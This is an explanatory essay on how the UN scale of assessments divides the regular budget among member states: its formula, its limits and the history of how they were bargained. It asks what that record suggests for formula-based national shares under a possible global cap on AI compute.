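# The UN scale of assessments as a model for formula-based compute shares

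## What is the UN scale of assessments, and what would a compute share be?

The scale of assessments is the table of percentages that sets how much of the United Nations' regular budget each of the 193 member states pays. Every three years a committee of experts recalculates the table from national income statistics, with relief for poorer states and an upper and a lower limit on any one share. The General Assembly, in which every member has one vote, then adopts the result. Some other international organisations use the same scale.

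Under the UN scale of assessments, governments have used a formula for decades to divide a fixed total among themselves. If states ever agreed to limit the world's AI computing power, they would have to divide that limit too, and revise the division as economies and technology changed. A formula might spare them some of the bargaining. How much depends on what a formula settles in practice, which the UN's experience can help show.

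### The legal basis

Article 17 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *About Finance and Budget*, makes the size of the budget and its division among members separate decisions. Its first paragraph gives the General Assembly the power to approve the budget, and its second obliges members to bear the expenses "as apportioned by the General Assembly". The Assembly can therefore cut the budget without changing any member's percentage. It did so recently, when the regular budget fell from $3.72 billion in 2025 to $3.45 billion in 2026 (IISD, *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*) and the scale stayed the same.

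The criterion for dividing the expenses comes from rule 160 of the United Nations' *General Assembly Rules of Procedure*, since Article 17 gives none. Under that rule, the Committee on Contributions advises the Assembly on dividing the expenses "broadly according to capacity to pay". As with an income tax, a state with more income pays more. The word "broadly" leaves room for the ceiling, the floor and the reliefs.

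Rule 160 also keeps a scale in place for at least three years once the Assembly has fixed it, unless there have clearly been substantial changes in members' relative capacity to pay. Relative capacity matters because the percentages must sum to 100. A cut in one state's share therefore raises the share of at least one other, and a state's share can rise in a year when its income fell, if other incomes fell further. The same would be true of any division of a fixed quantity of computing power.

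### One cycle, from statistics to table

The present scale covers 2025 to 2027 and starts from each country's gross national income (GNI), the total income of its residents, for 2017 to 2022. The 2022 figures were the newest available when the experts met in June 2024, since national accounts become available about two years late. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024), only 104 of the 193 members had supplied their 2022 figures through the annual questionnaire from the UN's Statistics Division. The Division took figures for another 53 from the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and other official sources. It estimated the last 36, in most cases from official figures for gross domestic product. Governments also revise their numbers afterwards, sometimes by enough that their shares in the approved scale would have been quite different.

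The Committee on Contributions has 18 members, no two from the same state, whom the Assembly appoints for three-year terms. It normally meets in June and tries to reach decisions without a vote. In 2024 it noted that the Assembly had sent it no recent guidance on the method, so it applied the existing method to the new data, decided case by case which exchange rates to use for a few troubled currencies, and reported the results.

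The report then goes to the Fifth Committee, the Assembly's budget committee, as the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* page explains. All members sit on this committee, where governments negotiate. The autumn 2024 session opened with an argument about whether to change the method at all, which the United Nations' *Chair Calls for Fresh Ideas, Pragmatism to Tackle Many Challenges* summarises. The session ended on 24 December. After Russia unexpectedly asked for a recorded vote, the committee approved the scale by 151 votes to 5 with one abstention, as the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.72 Billion Budget for 2025* reports. The full Assembly adopted it the same day by 157 votes to 5 with 2 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record, and the new percentages applied from 1 January.

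Because of this calendar, the scale always lags behind the world economy. In 2027, the last year of the current scale, states will pay according to their incomes from five to ten years earlier. The next table is due in December 2027.

The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) contains the current percentages. A few appear below, with the amount each implies on the 2026 budget. Each dollar figure is the percentage multiplied by the budget, before any credits or adjustments.

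| Member state | Share, 2025–2027 (per cent) | Implied amount, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000 | $759 million |
| China | 20.004 | $690 million |
| Japan | 6.930 | $239 million |
| India | 1.106 | $38 million |
| Bangladesh | 0.010 | $345,000 |
| Smallest share (28 states, among them Bhutan and Tuvalu) | 0.001 | $34,500 |

The three states at the top of the table and Germany (5.692 per cent) together pay more than half of the budget. The rates reflect both measured income and limits that governments chose. The United States is at the 22 per cent ceiling, Bangladesh is at the 0.01 per cent ceiling for the least developed countries (a UN category for the poorest and most vulnerable states), and the 28 smallest payers are at the floor. China's 20.004 per cent, by contrast, comes out of the calculation. Experts calculate the scale, but in the resolution the Assembly reaffirms that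 determining it remains the Assembly's prerogative. A state can lose its Assembly vote once its arrears reach two full years' contributions.

### Compute, a cap and a share

In AI policy, compute means the processing power of the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI systems. Two common measures are installed capacity, which is the number and performance of the chips in a country's data centres, and the number of arithmetical operations a developer uses to train a system. For large systems, the number of operations reaches figures like 10^23. The two measures can diverge because a country may own idle chips or rent chips abroad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets its restrictions in operations because these are relatively easy to define and measure.

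A global compute cap would be an agreed limit on the total compute of all states together. It differs from a limit on single training runs, such as that draft's prohibition on more than 10^23 operations of further training on existing AI systems. A limit on training runs applies equally to everyone, so there is nothing to divide. Under a global cap, states would have to decide how to divide the total. A compute share is the fraction of the cap that one state may hold or use.

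Suppose states capped the world's stock at 20 million chips of a standard type. A state with a 5 per cent share could then hold one million. If the states later raised the cap to 22 million and kept the shares the same, it could hold 1.1 million. The cap corresponds to the UN budget and the shares to the scale, so a UN-style formula would set only the shares. The analogy is limited, because a UN share determines how much a state must pay, while a compute share would determine how many chips it may hold.

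No international compute cap or system of national compute shares is currently in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) described international proposals for governing compute as being at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage", and noted that they depend on technical tools, such as metering built into the chips, that are not yet good enough for the purpose. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight of the more detailed proposals for international AI agreements, and only some of them specify any compute threshold.

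### Form, parameters and data

"Agreeing on a formula" can mean several things, because a formula has three components and states can agree on or dispute each one separately.

The form is the sequence of steps. For the UN scale it runs, very roughly, from national income through deductions for debt and for low income per head to the upper and lower limits. The parameters are the numbers inside those steps: the 22 per cent ceiling, the 0.001 per cent floor, the 80 per cent that governs the strength of the relief for poorer states, and the base periods of three and six years over which the UN averages income. The data are the statistics that go in, which for the UN means income, population, external debt and exchange rates. If *F* stands for the form, *p* for the parameters and *d* for a year's data, the shares are

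*s* = *F*(*p*, *d*).

A change in the form, the parameters or the data changes what countries pay, and the United Nations report on the 2024 session has an example of each. On form, the Committee has discussed at length whether to keep calculating separate scales for the three-year and six-year periods and averaging them, or to average the incomes first and calculate one scale. The two methods give somewhat different shares even with the same parameters and data. On parameters, the Statistics Division advised that the base period was the most significant single element of the method, but that no base period was technically better than any other. Expertise therefore cannot settle which one to use. On data, Iran, Lebanon and Libya asked the Committee in the spring of 2024 to review the exchange rate it used to convert their incomes into dollars. The Committee used a rate other than the market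 rate for Iran and Lebanon but kept the market rate for Libya.

The boundaries between form, parameters and data are less clear than the notation suggests. Setting the ceiling at 100 per cent, for example, removes a step from the formula, so a change in a parameter can change the form. Poor data can also determine the form. An intergovernmental working group agreed in 1995 that gross national disposable income, which adds net transfers such as remittances to national income, was in theory the best measure of capacity to pay. But the UN still uses GNI, and by June 2024 only 65 members had reported disposable income for 2022. Delegates still use the distinction when it suits them. In December 2024 Russia proposed an amendment about how the UN collects and presents statistics, and Hungary, speaking for the European Union, objected that the Fifth Committee's job was to determine the formula and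 not to question the data. The amendment failed by 67 votes to 21, with 51 abstentions.

One alternative is open renegotiation, in which states bargain over the percentages *s* directly and no agreed method constrains the result. The opposite is indexation, in which a share changes whenever a published statistic changes, without a new decision, as when a pension rises with consumer prices. Under indexation, *F* and *p* stay fixed, new *d* arrives, and the new *s* takes effect.

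One part of the UN formula is already indexed. States get relief if their income per head is below a threshold, which used to be a dollar figure, $1,000 in 1948 and $2,600 by 1992. Since the 1995–1997 scale, the threshold has been the average income per head across the membership, so it rose without negotiation from a little under $5,000 for the 2001–2003 scale to about $11,000 for 2022–2024.

The scale is a hybrid of a formula and a vote. New data change the percentages every three years, but only after the Assembly votes on the complete table and restates the method in the same resolution. It has restated essentially the same method for nine consecutive scales, starting with the one for 2001–2003. The formula has a strong record in one respect, because nobody in the Fifth Committee has to propose a percentage for an individual country such as Japan. But in 2024 delegates were still disputing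 a parameter, calling the 22 per cent ceiling a distortion, and Russia forced a vote over data.

Agreeing on a formula for compute shares might not end the bargaining between states. They might settle the form of the formula but keep bargaining over its parameters every few years, continuing the old argument in new terms. Or they might fix the parameters too, and then put pressure on the statistics and whoever compiles them. The UN's experience is therefore useful for examining which of the three, form, parameters or data, governments actually stop bargaining over once they have a formula.

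## How does the formula turn national income into a percentage of the budget?

The UN General Assembly describes the formula in eight short items in the resolution that contains the 2025–2027 scale. The list omits the order of the steps and, in most cases, any rule about who pays for each relief. An annex to the UN report on the 2024 session of the Committee on Contributions gives those details in a ten-step procedure.

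The UN carries out the first nine steps twice, once with incomes for 2020–2022 and once with incomes for 2017–2022, and averages the two results in the tenth step. This average is the machine scale, meaning the percentages the formula produces before any political change. There was no political change in 2024, and the percentages the Assembly adopted in December match the June machine scale to three decimal places for all 193 members.

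Relief moved between states is measured in points, each equal to one percentage point of the scale. The table below follows Bangladesh and Australia through the six-year run, using the UN's worked example.

| Stage, six-year run (per cent) | Bangladesh | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members' total income | 0.445 | 1.609 |
| After the debt-burden adjustment | 0.440 | 1.628 |
| After the low per capita income adjustment | 0.160 | 1.999 |
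| After the floor | 0.160 | 1.998 |
| After the ceiling for least developed countries | 0.010 | 2.004 |
| After the 22 per cent ceiling | 0.010 | 2.088 |
| Final share, averaged with the three-year run | 0.010 | 2.040 |

### Income in dollars

The calculation begins with GNI in each country's own currency. For each year the UN's Statistics Division divides that figure by an exchange rate, and then it averages the years. For the six-year run,

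average GNI = (1/6) × (GNI₁/*e*₁ + GNI₂/*e*₂ + … + GNI₆/*e*₆),

where *e* is the number of units of national currency per dollar in that year. A state's first percentage is its average GNI divided by the sum of all members' averages.

Exchange rates can affect a country's share more than economic growth does. Between 2017 and 2022 Japan's economy grew by 0.2 per cent a year in real terms but, because the yen lost value, shrank by 2.7 per cent a year in dollars. Japan's share of members' income fell from 6.144 per cent in the calculation for 2022–2024 to 5.500 per cent in the one for 2025–2027.

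The UN normally converts national income to dollars at the annual average exchange rate that each country's monetary authority reports to the International Monetary Fund. It calls this a market exchange rate even where the government has fixed it. When inflation is high, a fixed rate can badly distort the dollar figure. If domestic prices double and the official rate doesn't change, the country's income in dollars doubles although it produces no more. Lebanon's prices rose by an average of 51 per cent a year over the period, and its income looked much larger at the market exchange rate than at any alternative rate.

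The Committee runs two checks to find such cases. First, it compares growth in a state's income per head, in dollars, with growth across the membership, and treats a ratio from 0.67 to 1.5 as normal. Second, it compares an index of how far each currency's exchange rate has kept pace with prices against the average, and treats a ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 as normal. In 2024 the Committee used these checks to identify Angola, Iran, Lebanon, South Sudan, Sudan, Venezuela and Yemen.

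The Committee reviewed the figures for the seven countries that the checks identified and replaced the exchange rate for three of them: Iran and Lebanon for 2018–2022, and Venezuela for all six years. It instead used the annual price-adjusted rate of exchange, which corrects the market rate each year for the difference between inflation in the country and in the United States. The Committee had little alternative for Venezuela, which had a market rate only for 2017 and whose prices rose by an average of about 3,600 per cent a year.

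Iran had asked instead for the operational exchange rate, which the UN uses for its own transactions in the country. That rate would have given Iran a lower income than the price-adjusted one. One member of the Committee supported the request, and the others did not. A group of experts therefore used discretion over an input before any percentage was calculated, within a rule that the Assembly wrote. At its June 2025 session, the Committee recommended keeping the case-by-case approach, according to the UN summary of its conclusions.

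### The deduction for external debt

Next, the UN subtracts part of each eligible state's external debt from its income. Each year's deduction is an eighth, or 12.5 per cent, of everything the state owes abroad, on the assumption that it repays its debt over eight years. Only principal counts, because GNI is already net of interest paid abroad. If *G* is a state's average income and *D* its average debt, its new share is

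*s* = (*G* − 0.125*D*) / (sum of *G* − 0.125*D* over all members),

with *D* set to zero for states that do not qualify.

States qualify if their income per head is below the World Bank's line for high-income countries, which averaged $13,017 for this scale. The World Bank's International Debt Statistics database covers 121 of these states. The UN asked the other qualifying states for figures through their missions in New York, and three replied. In the World Bank's figures for 2017–2022, the average repayment period was about 9.5 years, longer than the assumed eight.

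In the 2025–2027 scale this step moves 0.766 points in total. It has little effect on most states, including Bangladesh, but it substantially cuts the shares of a few whose debts are very large relative to their incomes. Mozambique's share, averaged over both runs, falls from 0.017 to 0.009 per cent. China gets the largest reduction in absolute terms, 0.094 points, because its economy is much bigger than those of the other eligible states.

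Other states cover this relief through higher shares. The deductions reduce total income by about 1.2 per cent, so the share of a state with no deduction rises by about 1.2 per cent. Australia's, for example, goes from 1.609 to 1.628. An eligible state's share can also rise if it has little debt. The adjustment lowers a state's share only if an eighth of its debt exceeds about 1.2 per cent of its annual income, which means its debt must be more than roughly a tenth of its income. The UN applied the adjustment to 124 states, and three of them ended up with slightly higher shares than before.

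### The relief for low income per head

The low per capita income adjustment shifts more percentage points than all the other steps combined. Before this step, a poor country of 170 million people could have the same share as a small rich country with the same total income. The adjustment takes into account how many people that income has to support.

It requires two numbers. The first is the threshold *T*, the average GNI per head of the entire membership, which was $11,473 in the six-year run and $11,897 in the three-year run. The UN gets it by dividing the members' combined income over the period by their combined population, using the mid-year estimates of its own Population Division. The second number is the state's own income per head, *y*, after the debt deduction. If *y* is below *T*, the state's share *s* becomes

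*s* × (1 − 0.8 × (*T* − *y*)/*T*).

The fraction (*T* − *y*)/*T* measures how far the state is below the threshold, and 0.8 is the gradient, the strength of the relief. Bangladesh had a debt-adjusted income of $2,356 per head in the six-year run:

- (11,473 − 2,356)/11,473 = 0.795, so Bangladesh was 79.5 per cent below the threshold
- 0.8 × 0.795 = 0.636, so its share falls by 63.6 per cent
- 0.440 × (1 − 0.636) = 0.160

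The same expression can be written as *s* × (0.2 + 0.8*y*/*T*), so a state with almost no income per head would keep a fifth of its share. A state at half the threshold would keep 60 per cent, and one just below the threshold would keep nearly all of its share.

A poor state's share grows faster than its economy, because its percentage reduction shrinks as its income per head rises. If a state with Bangladesh's income per head becomes 1 per cent richer per person while the threshold stays the same, its share after relief rises by about 1.45 per cent. For a state just below the threshold, the rise is about 1.8 per cent.

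The definition is slightly inconsistent because the UN subtracts debt from a state's own income per head but not from the average it compares that income with. This makes states with debt look somewhat poorer relative to the threshold than they are. If the UN subtracted debt from both figures, the six-year threshold would fall to $11,335 and the relief would shrink from 8.537 points to 8.277, but the number of recipients would not change.

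### Who pays for the relief

The states above the threshold take on these points in proportion to their debt-adjusted shares, except for the United States, which takes none because it is at the 22 per cent ceiling.

The United States takes on none of the points from this relief because its share will end at 22 per cent whatever happens in this step. Any points added to its share would come off again when the UN applies the ceiling and spreads the excess over nearly all other members, including the poorer ones. Recipients of the relief would then lose part of it. On the six-year figures, the United States would have taken on about 3.4 of the 8.537 points. Roughly 1.4 of those, or about a sixth of the total relief, would have come back to the states that the relief was meant to help.

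The remaining states above the threshold held 37.540 per cent of debt-adjusted income in the six-year run, so each of their shares rises by

8.537 / 37.540 = 22.7 per cent.

For Australia this gives 1.628 × 1.227, or about 2.00 per cent.

An illustrative chart in the Committee's report gives a different figure, a 13.6 per cent increase for every state above the threshold. This is the same 8.537 points divided by the income share of all the states above the threshold, including the United States, which is about 62.8 per cent of the total. At 13.6 per cent, Australia would have gone up to only 1.85 per cent. Elsewhere the report confirms that the final scale uses the method in which the ceiling state absorbs nothing, so states actually faced an increase of 22.7 per cent in the six-year run. The lower figure understates the added burden on richer states by two fifths.

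### The floor and the two ceilings

The last three adjustments are limits with no basis in the income data, and the UN applies them in a fixed order.

First, the formula raises any share below 0.001 per cent to that level. In this scale it raised the shares of 14 states, including Tuvalu, Palau and Tonga, and lowered all other shares except that of the United States in proportion. Another 14 states pay the minimum but reach 0.001 per cent without this adjustment. The effect on other states is tiny because each of the 14 raised shares gains less than 0.001 percentage points, for a total below 0.014. In the table, Australia's share changes only in the last decimal.

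The next step caps the share of each least developed country at 0.01 per cent. The cap applied to eight of the 45 countries in that category: Angola, Bangladesh, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Myanmar, Nepal, Uganda and Tanzania. It shifted 0.219 percentage points, about 0.158 of them from Bangladesh, to all other states except the United States and those at the floor. India's share therefore rose from 1.052 to 1.055 per cent.

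Because of this ceiling, Bangladesh would pay 0.010 per cent with or without the two earlier adjustments. Its bill depends on its membership of the category, which a state can leave as it develops. The ceiling stops applying with the first scale that the Assembly adopts after the state leaves. According to the United Nations, a country due to leave in 2026 therefore keeps the ceiling until the end of 2027. On the data behind the current scale, Bangladesh would pay about 0.176 per cent without the ceiling, which is some $6 million of the 2026 budget instead of $345,000.

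Finally, the UN cuts the United States' share to 22 per cent and distributes the excess proportionally among all states that are neither at the floor nor at the lower ceiling. Averaged over the two runs, the excess is 3.283 points, or about $113 million of the 2026 budget. Poorer states that receive relief for low income per head do not pay for that relief, but they do help pay for the ceiling.

The ceiling is worth more to the United States than the 3.283 points, because it also exempts the country from paying for the relief. Without a ceiling, the United States would have had to take on the same 13.6 per cent increase as the others, and its share in the six-year run would have been between 28 and 29 per cent.

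### Averaging the two runs

The final share is the simple average of the results for the three-year and six-year periods. Because the years 2020 to 2022 fall in both periods, each has a weight of about a quarter in the initial income shares, while each year from 2017 to 2019 has a weight of about a twelfth.

Averaging brought Australia down from 2.088 per cent in the six-year run to 2.040, so its result in the three-year run was about 1.992. The three-year result was lower even though Australia's share of income was higher in that period, at about 1.633 per cent against 1.609. This is because China's income per head was above the threshold in the three-year run, so China helped pay for the relief. In the six-year run, China was below the threshold and received a little relief itself. As a result, the relief added about 0.23 percentage points to Australia's share in the three-year run, against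 0.37 in the six-year run.

Averaged over the two periods, China's income per head was $11,683, and the membership's average was $11,685. If the UN had averaged the incomes first and run the formula only once, China would probably have fallen just below the threshold and contributed nothing to the relief. In 2024, the choice between one run and two affected the bill of every large payer except the United States.

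The Committee's report gives the size of the low per capita income adjustment as 7.897 points, averaged over both runs, with 130 states benefiting. This is a net figure that counts only the states whose shares fall on average. China's share rises on average, so the total omits the relief China received in the six-year run.

### From income share to final share

The next table contains the same stages for four large economies, averaged over the two runs.

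| Stage, average of both runs (per cent) | United States | China | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of members' total income | 24.976 | 18.448 | 5.500 | 3.153 |
| After the debt-burden adjustment | 25.283 | 18.354 | 5.568 | 3.112 |
| After the low per capita income adjustment | 25.283 | 19.319 | 6.595 | 1.052 |
| After the floor | 25.283 | 19.316 | 6.594 | 1.052 |
| After the ceiling for least developed countries | 25.283 | 19.374 | 6.614 | 1.055 |
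| After the 22 per cent ceiling | 22.000 | 20.004 | 6.930 | 1.106 |

The United States pays 2.976 percentage points less than its share of income, entirely because of the 22 per cent ceiling. The debt adjustment by itself would have raised its share slightly.

Japan's share of the budget is 1.430 percentage points higher than its share of income. Relief for poorer states adds 1.027 points, and the ceiling on the American share adds 0.316. The rest comes from the debt adjustment and the ceiling for the least developed countries.

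India's gap is 2.047 points in the other direction, and almost all of it comes from the relief for low income per head. That step reduces India's share by 2.060 points, which is more than a quarter of the Committee's net total for the whole membership. The 22 per cent ceiling then adds back 0.051 points.

The last step is supposed to raise all the remaining shares in the same proportion, but China's rises by only 3.3 per cent, while those of Japan, Germany, Brazil and India each rise by about 4.8 per cent. Most likely, China also reached the 22 per cent ceiling in the three-year run, and the UN cut off the excess. Its six-year result would then have been about 18.0 per cent, and the average of 18.0 and 22 is the 20.0 per cent that China pays. The Committee reports that only one country benefited from the ceiling, which is correct for the averaged figures but probably not for the three-year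 run alone.

Above the threshold, a member's rate no longer depends on its income per head. Norway, with about $88,800 per head, and Poland, with about $15,900, both pay roughly 1.26 times their share of income, as do Germany, Ireland and Luxembourg. Rates therefore rise with income per head only among the poorer members, and the scale works like a flat tax for the richer ones, apart from the discount for the United States.

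The limits also determine which states' income statistics affect their own assessments. Bangladesh would still pay 0.010 per cent if its measured income were halved or doubled, and the United States would still pay 22 per cent if its income were a tenth higher. That rise in American income would also hardly change how the other 78 per cent is divided, because the other states' shares depend on their incomes relative to one another, and American income affects them almost only by raising the threshold. For states between the limits, such as India and Japan, a revision of national income or a different exchange rate directly changes the bill.

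## How were the ceiling, the floor and the relief for poorer states bargained into the formula?

The UN began without a formula. In 1946 the General Assembly told the Committee on Contributions to divide expenses broadly according to capacity to pay and to treat national income as the fairest guide, but said it was "impossible to arrive at any definite formula". The Committee had to allow for low income per head, war damage and a country's ability to obtain foreign currency, but the Assembly did not specify how large these allowances should be. The instructions appear in an annex to the Committee's *Draft Report of the Committee on Contributions* (1976).

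Over the next five decades, governments replaced most of this discretion with fixed numbers. The table lists the main steps, taken from a history of the method in the United Nations report on the 2024 session.

| Scale | Base period | Threshold | Gradient (per cent) | Ceiling (per cent) | Floor (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 1 year | $1,000 | 40 | 39.89 | 0.04 |
| 1954 | 3 years | $1,000 | 50 | 33.33 | 0.04 |
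| 1974–1976 | 3 years | $1,500 | 60 | 25 | 0.02 |
| 1978–1979 | 7 years | $1,800 | 70 | 25 | 0.01 |
| 1983–1985 | 10 years | $2,100 | 85 | 25 | 0.01 |
| 1995–1997 | 8 and 7 years, averaged | Average income | 85 | 25 | 0.01 |
| 1998–2000 | 6 years | Average income | 80 | 25 | 0.001 |
| 2001–2003 | 6 and 3 years, averaged | Average income | 80 | 22 | 0.001 |

### The ceiling falls to 25 per cent

The first ceiling already gave the United States a large discount. The country paid 39.89 per cent, while Holbrooke (2000), its ambassador to the UN, estimated in *Ambassador Holbrooke's Remarks on UN Dues Reform* that it had roughly half of the world's output in the post-war years.

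In 1948 the Assembly resolved that in normal times no member should pay more than a third of the budget. It also resolved that no member should pay more per head than the largest payer. This per capita ceiling protected small rich states such as Sweden until the Assembly abolished it in 1974.

The United Nations report on the Committee's 1950 session explains how one of the early cuts worked. The Committee raised the shares of 14 states by a total of 1.34 percentage points and lowered those of seven others by 0.34, which left one point for further reductions. The United States' share fell by 0.87 points, from 39.79 to 38.92 per cent, and Sweden's fell by the remaining 0.13. The Soviet Union accounted for 0.64 points of the increases, almost half, and Poland, Czechoslovakia, Ukraine and Byelorussia (the last two had their own seats) together accounted for another 0.29. The Committee justified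 the changes by better statistics and recovery from the war, and as a rule it changed no share by more than about 10 per cent in a year.

Later cuts were easier because the UN was growing. When a state joins, its share pushes the total above 100 per cent, so some existing members' shares can fall without others rising. The Assembly capped the largest share at one third from 1954. In 1957, after 22 more states had joined, it lowered the limit to 30 per cent "in principle" and ruled that no other member's percentage should rise as a result. The other existing members still gave something up, since their own shares could have been reduced instead.

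The US share had fallen only to 31.52 per cent in the 1971–1973 scale when the Assembly set a new limit of 25 per cent in December 1972. The Assembly again told the Committee to offset the reduction with the shares of new members and normal increases from economic growth. The two German states joined in 1973 and together paid 8.32 per cent in the next scale. That was more than the 6.52 points by which the US share had to fall, which probably explains why it reached the new limit at once.

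### Relief for poorer states

The Assembly adopted two other resolutions on the same day in December 1972. In one, it halved the floor to 0.02 per cent, objecting that the ceiling had come down twice while the floor had not moved since 1946. It also noted that the poorest members gained nothing from the relief formula, because the floor stopped their shares from falling. In the other, it asked the Committee to update the relief for countries with low income per head. The three resolutions look like a package that offered something to both the largest payer and the much more numerous poor states.

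Lowering the floor cost the other members little. In the scale that the UN Committee on Contributions proposed in 1976, 81 of the 144 members were at the floor and together paid 1.62 per cent of the budget. Halving the floor again, as the UN did in 1978, could therefore shift at most 0.81 percentage points from those states to everyone else. The UN next lowered the floor in the 1998–2000 scale, to 0.001 per cent. The old floor of 0.01 per cent then became the maximum for the least developed countries, whose shares the UN had protected from increases since 1983.

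The relief for low income per head cost the richer states more, and inflation forced governments to keep revisiting it. Because the threshold is set in dollars, rising prices lift poor countries' measured incomes towards it and shrink their relief, even if the countries are no better off. By 1976, 36 members had incomes per head above the $1,500 threshold that had taken effect two years earlier. The Committee studied several alternatives and chose a threshold of $1,800 and a gradient of 70 per cent.

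The new threshold was 20 per cent higher, but members' total income in dollars had grown by 49 per cent between the two base periods. The steeper gradient partly offset this. The 1948 formula cut the share of a country with an income of $200 per head by 32 per cent, and the 1977 formula cut it by 62 per cent. India's share, which also depended on its growth relative to other countries, fell from 1.20 to 0.70 per cent in the 1976 proposal.

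The UN raised the threshold three more times, to $2,600 in the 1992–1994 scale, before replacing it with average income per head. The first averages, for the two base periods, were $3,055 and $3,198. Countries a little below the average gained the most from this change. A country with an income of $2,500 per head got a reduction of about 3 per cent under the 1992 formula. Under the 1998 formula, when the average was $4,318, a country with the same income got a reduction of about 34 per cent, even though the gradient had dropped from 85 to 80. The lower gradient saved richer states some money, but the higher threshold had a much larger effect on middle-income countries.

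### Longer base periods and the allowance for debt

In 1976 the Committee also had to deal with the oil price rises and the end of fixed exchange rates. Based on income data for 1972–1974, some shares would halve and others would rise by up to 300 per cent. Saudi Arabia's share was due to rise from 0.06 to 0.24 per cent, Iran's from 0.20 to 0.43 and Japan's from 7.15 to 8.66. Some delegates argued that oil income overstated capacity to pay because the oil would run out.

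The Committee proposed the new shares for three years, 1977 to 1979, but they lasted only one. For 1978 the UN switched to a seven-year base period, and from 1983 it used ten years. A long base period favours states whose incomes are growing quickly, because older, lower figures stay in the average. States in relative decline pay a larger share as a result, since their better years also count for longer.

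The Committee was already considering countries' external public debt in 1976, and it lowered individual shares where it thought repayments justified a reduction. The UN made debt relief a regular step in the method starting with the 1986–1988 scale. That scale also introduced a scheme of limits on how far a share could move from one scale to the next, which the UN phased out during the 1990s.

Another argument was over whether the debt step should deduct the repayments that countries actually made or a fixed fraction of their total debt. The UN used actual repayments for 1998 and the fixed fraction for 1999 and 2000. By then the base period had fallen to six years.

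### The conditions of the US Congress

In December 1997 the Assembly kept the ceiling at 25 per cent, although the United States owed $373 million on the regular budget at the end of that year. *Assembly adopts United Nations budget* reported that the Assembly did agree to consider reopening the scale in 1998, depending partly on whether members had paid.

In 1999 Congress authorised $926 million in three instalments to pay American arrears to the UN, under a law known as Helms-Biden after the Republican senator Jesse Helms and the Democratic senator Joe Biden. According to the debate in the Congressional Record (2001), the United States paid the first $100 million in December 1999, but would pay the second instalment, $582 million, only if the UN cut the ceiling to 22 per cent and the American share of peacekeeping costs to 25 per cent. The UN put the total debt much higher, at $1.586 billion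 in October 2000, according to Al Bawaba's *US Accepts Ted Turner Offer to Cover Part of UN Debt*.

The United States was under pressure too, because it risked losing its vote in the Assembly at the start of 2000 under the rule on two years' arrears. The Humanitarian Practice Network's *US Arrears to the UN* put the payment needed to avoid this at $153 million.

Holbrooke presented the American case to the Fifth Committee in October 2000. He regretted the arrears and argued that it was unhealthy for the UN to rely so heavily on one contributor. He also asked for a shorter base period, a deduction for actual debt repayments, and a "sliding gradient" under which the larger developing economies would pay more. He acknowledged that the scale was not a technical matter, saying that if it were, governments would have handed it to experts decades ago.

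The Assembly adopted the settlement without a vote on 23 December 2000. The resolution, which the UN General Assembly numbered 55/5 B, set the ceiling at 22 per cent and fixed the elements of the method until 2006. On the other three points the United States got much less:

- The base period was a compromise between the existing six years and something shorter. Averaging the six-year and three-year results, as the UN still does, gives recent incomes more weight than six years alone would. The UN had used the same device with eight and seven years in 1995–1997.
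- The debt deduction went back to the 1995–1997 method, a fixed fraction of total debt, and Holbrooke's proposal for actual repayments failed.
- The gradient stayed at 80 per cent for every country below the threshold.

Congress did not get its full peacekeeping condition either. The American share fell from about 31 per cent to just over 28, with further reductions to follow. Congress then raised the figure in its own law from 25 to 28.15 per cent so that it could release the money.

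According to the United Nations' *Assembly Approves New Scale of Assessments* (2000), Australia's delegate, speaking also for Canada and New Zealand, called the ceiling political rather than technical and said the lower figure was in return for payment of the arrears. Brazil objected to its increase and complained of distortions in its economic data, but did not block the agreement. Chile also faced a large increase and accepted it.

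### Who paid for the three points

Comparing shares before and after is the easiest way to look for the losers, but it is misleading on its own because the new scale also used new income data and a new base period. In the table, the 2000 shares come from *United Nations Regular Budget Contributions* (Browne and Blanchfield, 2006), and the later shares and credits come from the resolution.

The effect of the ceiling can be estimated separately. Lowering the United States' share from 25 to 22 per cent raises the other states' combined share from 75 to 78 per cent. Since the formula spreads the excess in proportion, almost every other share is 4 per cent higher than it would have been, and the cost to a state is about 3/78 of its new share. The estimates below use the 2003 shares.

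| Member state | Share in 2000 (per cent) | Share in 2001 (per cent) | Share in 2003 (per cent) | Estimated cost of the lower ceiling (points) | Credit for 2001 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.000 | 22.000 | 22.000 | – | – |
| Japan | 20.573 | 19.629 | 19.516 | 0.75 | none |
| Germany | 9.857 | 9.825 | 9.769 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| France | 6.545 | 6.503 | 6.466 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
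| United Kingdom | 5.092 | 5.568 | 5.536 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Brazil | 1.471 | 2.231 | 2.390 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| South Korea | 1.006 | 1.728 | 1.851 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| China | 0.995 | 1.541 | 1.532 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Japan took on the largest part of the American reduction, about a quarter of the three points, but its own share still fell because other changes in the scale lowered it by some 1.8 points. Brazil and South Korea had the most visible increases, but the lower ceiling accounts for only about a tenth of each. Part of the rest probably came from the end of the scheme of limits, which had slowed such increases until 2000.

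The last column results from an unusual arrangement for the first year. The Assembly adopted the scale only nine days before it took effect, so governments whose shares were rising had little time to find the money for 2001. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, offered $34 million, which USINFO (2000), a US State Department news service, described as equal to the gap that the American reduction left in the 2001 budget. Inter Press Service reported that the money went into a special fund for the State Department to use. Al Bawaba, citing the Washington Post, reported that during the talks Holbrooke had promised a voluntary American payment without saying that Turner had offered to cover it.

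The resolution notes that the United States has decided to pay an amount equal to 3 per cent of the 2001 assessments, and credits this amount to other members, without mentioning Turner. Members also bargained over the credits. If the Assembly had divided them in proportion to what the ceiling cost each member, Japan would have received the most, but it got nothing. China got back its whole estimated cost, and Germany, France and the United Kingdom got back nearly nine tenths of theirs. Brazil and South Korea received several times what the ceiling cost them, as compensation for their other increases. Those two states and the 15 members of the European Union received 2.19 of the 3 percentage points.

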